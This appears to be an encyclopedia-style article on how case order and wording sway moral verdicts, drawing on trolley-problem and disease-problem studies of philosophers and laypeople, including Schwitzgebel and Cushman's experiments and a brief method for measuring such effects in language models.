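# Order and Framing Effects in the Moral Judgments of Philosophers and Language Models

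## What are order and framing effects in moral judgment?

The same person can judge the same act differently depending on how the question is presented. An order effect is a change in a verdict caused by the sequence in which cases or options appear. For example, someone who reads story A and then story B may judge B differently from someone who reads B first. A framing effect is a change caused by describing the same facts or outcomes differently, such as by counting the people a rescue will save instead of the people who will die. Psychologists usually study both effects with short invented stories in which some people die so that others live. Philosophers follow the results closely because arguments in ethics often start from verdicts on stories like these.

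Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses "framing effect" for effects of both order and wording, but notes that psychologists and behavioural economists often use the term only for wording. The narrower use has the advantage of separating two kinds of effect that may have different causes. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, also distinguish the order of facts within a single story from the order of several stories. If a questionnaire lists possible answers, their order can vary too.

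### Switch, Push and Drop

Most experiments on order effects use versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed from the 1970s on. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander flips a railway switch to divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person (in some versions, a hiker with a large backpack) into the path of the boxcar, which will kill that person and stop the boxcar.

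Flipping the switch and pushing the man both kill one person and save five, yet people judge them differently. Typically, many respondents see nothing wrong with flipping the switch, and a few think it is a duty, but most say that pushing the man is not acceptable (summarised in Schwitzgebel, 2012, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*).

Push differs from Switch in at least two ways. The agent touches the victim, and the victim's body is what stops the boxcar. Drop removes the contact but keeps the role of the victim's body. The agent pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor, and the person above falls onto the track and stops the boxcar. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman used all three cases in one questionnaire, and their respondents rated Drop as worse than Switch but less bad than Push (*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite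 Training, Expertise and Reflection*). Contact seems to explain part of the difference between Push and Switch, but not all of it.

### The Doctrine of the Double Effect

The best-known candidate for that something else is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In Switch, the one person's death is a side effect, because diverting the boxcar would save the five even if the side-track were empty. In Push and Drop, the rescue would fail without the one person, so harming that person is a means of saving the five.

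The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that the defender does not intend the death and uses no more force than the defence needs. A traditional Catholic formulation sets four conditions:

- the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
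- the bad effect is not the means to the good effect;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The last condition means that a death is not excused merely because it is a side effect, contrary to a common misreading. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the aim is to relieve pain.

Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine is sound and whether it explains the trolley verdicts. Someone who pushes the man could claim to intend only that his body block the boxcar, and to regret his death. If that claim works, the death in Push is a side effect too. This is an instance of the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of it. Joshua Knobe's experiments also cast doubt on whether the doctrine explains the verdicts. They found that people are more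 willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so a person may first decide that pushing is wrong and only then classify the death as a means. Thomson changed her mind about Switch, and argued in 2008 that the bystander should leave the switch alone.

Researchers can study order effects without settling any of this. A person who accepts the doctrine has a reason to rate Push worse than Switch, and a person who rejects it may well rate them the same, but neither has a reason to let the answer depend on which case came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about the doctrine directly. At the end of their questionnaires, they asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one person as a side effect of saving several.

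### The disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In classroom questionnaires, they asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read the options in terms of lives saved, and another of 155 read them in terms of deaths.

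| | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 72% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

Both rows describe the same pair of programmes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. A one-third chance of saving all 600 saves 200 lives on average. Yet support for the certain programme fell by fifty percentage points when the wording changed.

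Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for less than the one before. With the "saved" wording, the reference point is 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain seems preferable to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. With the "die" wording, the reference point is no deaths, so deaths count as losses. Losing 600 people feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems preferable to 400 deaths for certain. People also tend to give moderate probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both preferences.

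Whether this counts as a moral judgment is debatable. The students were asked which programme they would favour, and Demaree-Cotton leaves the study out of her survey because choosing a course of action and judging its moral status may be different tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply, in effect, that a decision about the best course of action when other people's lives are at stake is itself a moral decision.

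### Early findings on the trolley cases

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied both the wording and the order of moral dilemmas. In their first study, half the participants read the dilemmas in a "kill" wording and half in a "save" wording, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers. For example, people agreed more readily with diverting the trolley when it was described as saving five people than when it was described as killing one.

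Their second study varied the order of the cases. Participants rated their agreement with each act from −5 to +5. In one series, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which a doctor saves five patients but a healthy person dies as a result. Petrinovich and O'Neill tested for an interaction between several factors at once and did not detect this order effect. Wiegmann and colleagues later compared the two averages directly and found a statistically significant difference. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded from their results as a whole that such effects exist but are not always large and do not always appear.

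### Why order and wording should not matter

Whether it is wrong to divert the boxcar depends on things like who will die, what the agent intends and what the alternatives are, not on what the person judging the case read a minute earlier or whether the story says "save" or "kill". Demaree-Cotton compares a change of wording to hearing the same story in a Scottish accent. Anyone who thinks the act is wrong in one telling is committed to thinking it wrong in the other.

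This reasoning does not require agreement about ethics. Suppose a person would call the diversion wrong after reading the "kill" version, but would have called it permissible after reading the "save" version. The act is the same in both, so at least one of the verdicts is mistaken, even if we don't know which. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, make the general point that a process is unreliable if it too often gives contrary verdicts on morally equivalent descriptions, because it cannot then be right most of the time. They think that how often is too often depends partly on what is at stake.

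The argument works only where the two versions are equivalent, and critics have questioned whether they are. David Mandel, a psychologist, argues that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first wording than in the second, so it is sensible to choose it in the first and reject it in the second. Similarly, reading Push first might draw someone's attention to a consideration that also bears on Switch, and changing a verdict for that reason is not obviously a mistake. Still, a reader who has thought both cases through should reach the same pair of verdicts in either order.

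### How researchers measure the effects

A person can read a case for the first time only once, so experimenters usually compare groups. They randomly assign people to one of two orders or wordings and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, temperament, moral outlook and everything else, so a difference too large to attribute to chance must come from the presentation. Some studies instead give each participant both wordings at different points. Of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 compared separate groups and 19 tested the same people twice.

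The answers may be choices or ratings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). They also counted equivalency ratings, in which a respondent gave two paired cases the same score, such as a 6 for both Push and Switch.

The odds ratio is a common measure of effect size for choices and other yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 60 of 100 people who read Switch first call the diversion acceptable, compared with 40 of 100 who read it second. The odds of acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the first group and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Dividing the other way round would give 0.44, which describes an effect of the same size, so a ratio well below 1 can indicate as large an effect as one well above it. Tversky and Kahneman's 72% and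 22% give an odds ratio of about 9.

For ratings, the usual measure is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If one group rates an act 4.0 on average, the other rates it 3.2, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then d is 0.8 divided by 1.6, or 0.5. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

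Group comparisons show only the net shift in verdicts. In the example with 60% and 40%, the order would change the verdicts of at least 20% of people. But the true share could be as high as 100% if some people shift towards acceptance and others shift away from it, because these shifts partly cancel out.

Experimenters can avoid this problem with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A new conversation normally starts with no record of the last one, so an experimenter can give the same model the same dilemma many times without it having a record of its earlier answers. The experimenter asks once in each order or wording, always in a fresh conversation. The flip rate is the share of dilemmas on which the verdict changes. If a model judges 200 dilemmas with the two answers listed in one order and then in the reverse order, and its verdict changes on 50 of them, the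 flip rate is 25%. Verdicts are compared by the content of the answer ("divert the boxcar"), not by the letter or number beside it.

Some of those 50 changes may have nothing to do with order. Language models commonly pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Repeating the 200 dilemmas with nothing changed shows how often this happens. If 16 verdicts change anyway, the noise floor is 8%, and only the other 17 percentage points of the 25% flip rate are evidence that order matters. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a noise floor, especially for dilemmas on which the model was already close to evenly divided.

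Professional philosophers are a useful test group because they know these cases and principles well. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the "expertise defence", which holds that biases in laypeople do not discredit trained judgment. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and in others. The same question arises for language models because people ask them for moral advice, and two people with the same problem should not get opposite advice just because they listed the options in a different order.

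## Do professional philosophers' moral verdicts change with order and wording?

Two experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order and wording change professional philosophers' moral verdicts about as much as other people's. Nearly all earlier evidence came from people without philosophical training, so philosophers could still argue that their expertise protected them from these effects (the "expertise defence"). Daily Nous suggests that this defence may only have delayed the challenge, because giving experts the same questionnaires is fairly easy.

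In the 2012 experiment, the order in which philosophers saw the cases changed their verdicts and also seemed to change which general principles they accepted afterwards. In a larger experiment, published in 2015, order again changed philosophers' verdicts, but not their support for the Doctrine of the Double Effect.

### The 2012 experiment

The 2012 experiment compared professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. The philosophers had graduate degrees in the subject, and most came from departments that appear in a well-known ranking of PhD programmes. Everyone judged pairs of cases in varying order. The pairs were of three types:

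- **Double effect:** versions of the trolley problem, such as Push and Switch.
- **Moral luck:** the same conduct with a harmless or a terrible result, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree or hits a girl.
- **Action and omission:** actively harming someone or failing to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person or not offering one's own.

Philosophers have written a great deal about all of these contrasts, and each involves a principle that would justify judging the two cases differently. The participating philosophers had probably seen these contrasts before and had a chance to form a view on them.

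On the trolley pair, equivalency ratings were more common when Push came first:

| Group | Same score, Switch first | Same score, Push first | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% | 15 |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 |

The last row covers 91 people who reported a philosophy PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics. Their shift is the largest in the table, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. So the table isn't good evidence that ethicists are worse than other people at ignoring order, and it gives no sign that they are better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report order effects of similar size in all the groups across the three types of case.

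In the trolley pair, order mainly affected judgments about Switch. In the deliberately simplified account in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, people who read Push first tend to call the pushing bad and then call flipping the switch similarly bad. People who read Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch but still condemn the pushing, so they score the two cases differently.

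In the discussion below *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel says that both pairs of action and omission cases he and Cushman used showed order effects, but in opposite directions. The philosopher Sam Rickless suggested there that the cases mixed in other considerations, such as who owned the life vest and whether helping meant sacrificing oneself. Schwitzgebel agreed that different pairs would probably have worked better. An order effect in either direction shows that verdicts are unstable, but the opposite directions made it hard to predict how order should affect judgments about the related principle.

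Schwitzgebel also recalled a trend for ethicists who broadly agreed with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right, to show larger order effects than those who favoured rival theories. This seems odd, because consequentialists have a principled reason to rate Push and Switch alike in either order. But he was reporting from memory, so the trend should carry little weight.

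### The shift in support for the Doctrine of the Double Effect

Everyone answered the question about the Doctrine at the end of the questionnaire, after reading every case, so the groups differed only in the order of the cases.

Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed the Doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. If order made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The direction fits the equivalency ratings, since reading Switch first makes people more likely to score the two cases differently, which the Doctrine would justify.

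The gap grew when *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* also took into account the order of a moral luck pair. Of the philosophers who had read both the trolley pair and the moral luck pair in the orders that encourage different scores, 70% endorsed the Doctrine. Of those who had read both pairs in the orders that encourage equal scores, 28% did. For philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

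These are very large shifts for a principle that most philosophers know well, but there are two reasons for caution. First, there were only 91 ethics PhDs, and the comparison leaves out anyone whose two pairs pulled in opposite directions, so each percentage for that group is based on a few dozen people at most. Second, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect endorsement of the Doctrine. Researchers who compare many combinations will find some large gaps by chance, so an unpredicted result needs a new test more than a predicted one does.

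Philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck also depended on the order of the cases, but their endorsement of a principle about action and omission did not. Among non-philosophers, order affected endorsement of the action-omission principle but not the moral luck principle. Schwitzgebel suspects that many non-philosophers didn't connect the abstract question about the Doctrine with trolley cases they had read much earlier. If he is right, philosophers' training made them more likely to adjust their principles to fit their verdicts, including verdicts that depended on order.

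*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* favours the interpretation that some philosophers reached a verdict partly because of the order of the cases, and then chose a principle to justify it, which Schwitzgebel calls post-hoc rationalisation. If they had been applying a principle they already held, reading the cases in a different order should not have changed how many of them held it.

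Jeremy Pierce, who commented on the post, objected that this treats a respectable method as a fallacy. Particularists, as he uses the term, think that moral theorists should start from judgments about cases and look for the principle that underlies them. On their view, a philosopher who adjusts the principle to fit the verdicts is doing what a theorist should do. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle reached this way could still be true, and that one could even defend it soundly. He objects that the philosopher's choice of principle depends on something the philosopher would not accept as a reason. The reply seems right on this point. A method that starts from verdicts is only as reliable as those verdicts, so a particularist has as much reason as anyone to worry if they depend on which case came first.

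Rickless pointed out that the Doctrine is only one way of distinguishing Push from Switch. A respondent could instead appeal to physical contact, or to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Schwitzgebel thought this made the result more surprising, because someone who had scored the two cases differently could justify that without the Doctrine and so had little pressure to endorse it.

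Order may also have influenced the published debate. In Thomson's Loop case, the side-track curves back to the main line, so the one person's body protects the five. Many moral philosophers think it is permissible to turn the trolley in such cases, and the philosopher Mike Otsuka wondered whether they think so because Thomson introduced Loop alongside a case like Switch. He gave a lecture class a case like Push, followed by a looping case of his own, before the students had seen anything like Switch. Most of those willing to answer judged the killing impermissible in both. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a show of hands in one class with no comparison group. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the trolley cases and the conclusions they reach.

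### The 2015 experiment

In their second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added problems that differ mainly in wording and looked for conditions under which the effects would shrink. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on those very dilemmas, or among those who said they already had stable opinions. Telling half of the respondents to reflect, and making them wait before answering, did not reduce the effects either.

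The researchers emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, leaving out departments they had approached for the 2012 experiment, and asked people to pass the link on to colleagues. They received responses from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Of the philosophers, 94% had a PhD in the subject, and 104 were professors who specialised in ethics. Another 167 listed ethics as an area of competence. These volunteers may not be typical of their profession, but that matters little for the comparison between orders, because each volunteer had the same chance of getting either one.

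Each respondent rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on the seven-point scale, where higher means worse. Respondents then answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, followed by questions about principles and then about their training and familiarity. Schwitzgebel and Cushman kept the runaway boxcar in every trolley case so that philosophers would recognise it. A philosopher who reads Switch can guess that something like Push is coming and allow for it before answering, so any protection that expertise offers against order effects had a good chance to appear.

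#### Ratings of the trolley cases

The average ratings of all respondents, philosophers and others together, depended on position:

| Case | Rating when first | Rating when second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Ratings of each case moved towards those of the case before it, and ratings of Switch moved furthest. The midpoint of the scale, 4, means "neither good nor bad", so on average people judged flipping the switch somewhat good if they read that case first, and very slightly bad if they had just read about someone who pushed or dropped a person onto the track.

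Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether these shifts were smaller for philosophers and found no evidence that they were in any of the three cases. With samples this large, the researchers would very probably have detected even a small difference.

Order also changed how often respondents gave two cases the same score. When Switch came first, 24% scored Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Both gaps are over 20 points, so for at least a fifth of respondents, order determined whether they treated the two cases as morally alike.

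Equal scores for Push and Switch were much less common in 2015 than in 2012, when more than half of every group gave them. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this, including the instructions to reflect, which made equal scores less common in both orders. The effect of order on the pair was still similar, at 15 to 19 points in the main groups in 2012 and 21 points in 2015.

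These percentages include non-philosophers, who made up about two-thirds of the sample. Combining the paper's separate figures for ethics specialists and other philosophers gives a rough estimate for philosophers as a whole. About 39% gave equal scores when Switch came first and about 53% when it came second, a shift of 14 points. The equivalent shift for non-philosophers works out at about 27 points, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .08). In 2012 the philosophers' shift had been slightly larger than other people's, so the two experiments do not show a consistent difference in either direction.

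They don't rule out a moderate one, though. The authors report a 95% chance of detecting an interaction odds ratio of 1.23, where an interaction means that order affects one group more than another. That sounds like a very sensitive test. But they coded each factor as +1 or −1, and with that coding the figure must be raised to the fourth power to compare the order effects of the two groups:

1.23 × 1.23 × 1.23 × 1.23 ≈ 2.3

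Suppose reading Push first multiplied the odds of an equal score by 2.5 for other academics but by only 1.1 for philosophers. The first number is about 2.3 times the second, so the test would almost certainly have detected the difference. It could easily have missed a smaller difference, such as 2.5 for other academics and 1.7 for philosophers. The equivalency ratings are therefore strong evidence against philosophers being nearly immune to order, but only weak evidence against their being somewhat less affected.

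#### The disease problem

The evidence on wording is clearer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked respondents about two hypothetical disasters. In one, a disease would kill 800 people unless something was done, and respondents chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-quarter chance of saving all 800. In the other, a nuclear meltdown would kill 600, and the risky option had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Each respondent saw both disasters, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. The results were similar for both disasters, so they combined them.

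On the first problem that people saw, the share who chose the risky programme was:

| Group | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 7.9 |
| Academics in other fields | 43% | 83% | 6.4 |

The figures for Tversky and Kahneman's students were 28% and 78%. The philosophers' figures were within a few points of these more than thirty years later, even though many of the philosophers had heard of the original study.

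The framing effect was slightly larger for philosophers than for the other academics, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty is smaller, relative to the size of the effect, than it was for the equivalency ratings. Converted in the same way, the reported confidence interval runs from a philosophers' odds ratio about three-quarters as large as the other academics' to one about twice as large. Even at the low end, the wording would change the philosophers' odds almost fivefold. It is hard to argue from these data that training in philosophy offers much protection against framing effects.

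Order mattered here too, for philosophers and others alike. When the wording changed from one problem to the next, people's answers to the second problem were closer to those typical of the first wording. For example, people who had started with "saved" were less likely to take the risk when the next problem was about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the first wording anchored the later judgment.

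Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this result against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". They argue that if this reading explained people's choices, the second problem should show the same pattern as the first, because the sentences are the same. Experts on framing effects should also show a smaller effect, since they presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. Both points give some reason to doubt Mandel's suggestion, but the first is weaker if people's reading of the numbers can change after they see the opposite wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that the effects might still be rational on some other account.

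### What did not replicate

The most striking claim of the 2012 experiment was that order changed philosophers' principles, but no such effect appeared in 2015. Support for the Doctrine was 59% among philosophers who read Switch first and 62% among those who read Push or Drop first. This small gap is in the opposite direction from the 2012 effect and could easily be due to chance.

| Philosophers who endorsed the Doctrine | Order that encourages different scores | Order that encourages equal scores |
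|---|---|---|
| 2012, trolley pair | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, trolley and moral luck pairs | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, both pairs, ethics PhDs only | 62% | 29% |
| 2015, trolley pair | 59% | 62% |

The small sample does not fully explain the 2015 result. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points opposite to the expected direction to 6 points in the expected direction, so a true effect of 16 points, the size found in 2012, is very unlikely under the 2015 conditions.

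The conditions had changed since the 2012 study, however. Half of the respondents saw Drop instead of Push, and half had instructions to reflect. The disease and nuclear problems came between the trolley cases and the question about the Doctrine, and there were no moral luck or action-omission cases. A third of the philosophers also knew of earlier research on how philosophers respond to trolley cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked separately at the 66 philosophers whose situation was closest to the original, those who saw Push, had no instructions to reflect and did not know of the earlier research. Support for the Doctrine was 55% in one order and 54% in the other. With so few people, the interval for the difference runs from −26 to +23 points, which is consistent with the 2012 effect, no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction.

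The authors think the mixed results fit their view that context influences which principles philosophers endorse. On this view, order might matter in one questionnaire and not in another because the surrounding cases differ. They could be right, but the same results would appear if the 2012 effect had been a chance finding, or much smaller than it looked. The 70% against 28% result has not been retested, because the 2015 questionnaire had no moral luck cases. For now, there is much better evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts than that it changes their principles.

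Non-philosophers were more likely to endorse the Doctrine when Push or Drop came first (58%) than when Switch did (51%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted the opposite, and the result is unexplained. They say they found the same thing in 2012, although Schwitzgebel said at the time that non-philosophers' answers were unrelated to order.

Responses to some principles did shift with the choice of cases, rather than their order. The 2015 questionnaire asked whether helping several people by harming one in a personal, face-to-face way is better than, worse than or the same as doing so less personally. Among philosophers, 22% of those who had seen Push answered "better", compared with 32% of those who had seen Drop. The order of the cases had no detectable effect on answers to this question. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the Doctrine after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop. The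 Doctrine treats the two cases alike, so seeing one instead of the other gave people no reason to change their minds about it. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction (63% against 57%), which could be due to chance.

### Familiarity, stable opinions and a specialism in ethics

Experts on these cases may resist order and framing effects better than other people, even if the average philosopher does not. Many philosophers know little about trolley cases. In the 2015 sample, 77% said they were familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. The corresponding figures for framing effects were 62%, 26% and 13%.

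Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reduction in order effects in any of these groups. If anything, philosophers who reported familiarity, expertise or stable opinions tended to show larger effects than the rest. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases equal scores when Switch came first, and 56% did when Push or Drop came first. Among the remaining philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%.

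The difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant (p = .06), so it does not establish that specialists are more easily swayed. It was also one of many subgroup comparisons, and one or two of those are likely to look impressive by chance. The paper recommends treating these results with caution.

The tests for smaller effects have a more serious problem. Comparisons between groups of philosophers had an 80% chance of detecting interaction odds ratios of 1.3 to 1.5, which become about 3 to 5 when raised to the fourth power. But reading Push or Drop first multiplied philosophers' odds of an equal score by only about 1.8. Even if one group of experts had been immune and the others had shown an effect of that size, the test would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence about whether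 familiarity or a stable opinion protects against order effects.

The specialists' own shift is better evidence. A change from 26% to 56% in a group of 99 people is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .004), so ethics specialists as a group are not immune to order effects. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on framing effects were not immune to wording in the disease problem, where the effect is so large that immunity would have been easy to see.

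The figures imply that order affected the answers of at least 30% of the specialists, but the other 70% might have given the same answer in either order.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman call their main result "surprising". They are still inclined to believe that order and framing would not much sway people with enough expertise, at least if those people have stable opinions and answer reflectively. For example, they wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson or John Martin Fischer, who have both written extensively on trolley cases, to rate Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other. But they have found no evidence that any level of expertise reduces these effects. Such evidence would be hard to get, because comparing two orders takes dozens of people in each group, and few philosophers have thought about these cases for as long as Thomson and Fischer.

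## Are philosophers better protected against other biases, and were they fairly tested?

Researchers have tested whether several irrelevant factors besides order and wording influence philosophers. Some affect ethicists as well as laypeople, ethicists may resist one or two better than laypeople do, and two early findings have not held up. The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that experiments with famous cases are a poor test of expertise, because most philosophers made up their minds about those cases long ago.

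### What the expertise defence predicts

The expertise defence is about intuitions, which in this debate are verdicts people reach without conscious reasoning. Kirk Ludwig, an early defender, compared philosophy with mathematics, where nobody trusts mathematicians less because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series. Ludwig, Timothy Williamson and others also think philosophical training sharpens skills such as noticing ambiguity and seeing which details of a case are relevant to the question. Williamson puts the burden of proof on the critics, and he thinks evidence about untrained people is not enough to discredit an established practice.

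In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) replied that the defence makes an empirical claim, and they checked it against psychological research on expertise. People usually become experts by getting prompt, clear feedback on many attempts, as chess players do when they make a bad move. A philosopher who misjudges a trolley case may never find out.

Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two ways philosophers could be experts. They might judge cases far better than other people, as chess masters play far better than club players. A master rated 2400 on the Elo scale of playing strength loses only about 0.6% of games against a typical club player, rated 1800. Or philosophers might judge cases much as other people do but be harder to mislead. The defence needs only this more modest claim, which predicts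 that irrelevant changes will shift ethicists' verdicts substantially less than laypeople's across a wide range of moral cases.

The defence therefore depends on whether the effect is much smaller in philosophers than in other people. Finding an effect in philosophers is not enough to refute it.

### Two findings that have not held up

*Moral intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) tested for the actor-observer difference, in which people judge an act differently when the story is about "you" than when it is about someone else.

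Their first experiment used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. If the traveller agrees to kill one of them, the captain will free the rest. The traveller was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. Forty undergraduates and 62 philosophers with PhDs judged whether the traveller was morally obligated to shoot. In the second experiment, 49 philosophers judged whether it was permissible for "you" or for "John" to flip the switch in the Switch case. The undergraduate figures for that case come from an earlier study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz.

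| Answered "yes" | Story about "you" | Story about someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Obligated to shoot, undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Obligated to shoot, philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to flip the switch, undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to flip the switch, philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Undergraduates were more likely to approve of the killing when someone else did it, while philosophers were more likely to approve when they did it themselves. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are not free of bias.

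They considered the objection that the difference is reasonable because philosophers may trust their own motives more than Jim's. They replied that a defender would have to show both that philosophers do trust their own motives more and that they are right to. They also accepted that their sample covered all branches of philosophy, so it provides little evidence about the narrower defence that only ethicists have expertise.

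The bigger problem is that the gap among philosophers amounts to only about eight people in the first experiment and six in the second, if the two versions went to groups of similar size. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later looked for the same effect in a study with much more statistical power and did not find it in philosophers or laypeople. In their guest post on Daily Nous, they call it "probably a non-effect in both groups" and mention another failed replication.

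The second finding comes from *Cleanliness is Next to Morality, Even for Philosophers*, in which Tobia, Chapman and Stich tested whether the smell of Lysol, a disinfectant, unconsciously influences moral judgments. They reported effects in both philosophers and non-philosophers, but the direction depended on the group and on whether the question was about "you" or a third person. Such a pattern is easy to get by chance, because a shift in either direction in any subgroup can look like an effect.

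Horvath reports that experiments of this kind have generally not proved robust, citing a 2014 paper by Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan. If the smell of disinfectant doesn't change anyone's moral judgments, the experiment can't show that philosophers share a weakness with laypeople, and it isn't evidence of their expertise either.

### Extra options in the Push case

Most people, including most moral philosophers, think it is wrong to push the man in Push. The philosopher Peter Unger claimed that this judgment would change if the agent had more options. *When killing the heavy man seems right* describes an early test that showed no significant effect with Unger's original materials but a significant one with adapted materials.

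In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) repeated the test with laypeople and ethicists. One version offered a choice between pushing and doing nothing, and the other added four intermediate options. Overall, the extra options raised ratings of pushing, and the ethicists were no less susceptible to this effect than the laypeople.

One could object that the available options are morally relevant, since a new option can make an old one worse. For example, pushing the man would be harder to excuse if the agent could use an emergency brake instead. But it is less clear how extra options could make pushing more acceptable when pushing and doing nothing are still available and have the same results as before.

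Horvath thinks the most striking result came from comparing people who saw the two-option version first with people who saw the six-option version first. The difference was highly significant among ethicists and not significant among laypeople. This makes a large advantage for the ethicists unlikely, but it doesn't show that they are more easily swayed, because two groups with similar shifts can fall just on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

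### Five biases in one experiment

Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study is the best evidence that ethicists might have some advantage. It compared laypeople with people who had a master's degree or PhD in philosophy and worked in ethics. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plans before they collected the data. Each participant judged five moral scenarios, all worded either to raise or to lower agreement with a moral claim.

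In the Focus scenario, Carl is standing on a pier and sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He could divert it by making loud noises, but it would then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed.

Daily Nous gives the results for each scenario. In the table, a "clear" effect was significant on a standard two-sided test, and a "weak" effect was significant only on a more lenient one-sided test.

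| Scenario | What varied | Laypeople | Ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the claim mentions the people saved or the person killed | Clear | None detected |
| Prospect | The "saved" or "die" wording of the disease problem | Clear | Clear |
| Accounting | How people mentally group gains and losses | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | Whether the person judging is the actor or an observer | None detected | None detected |
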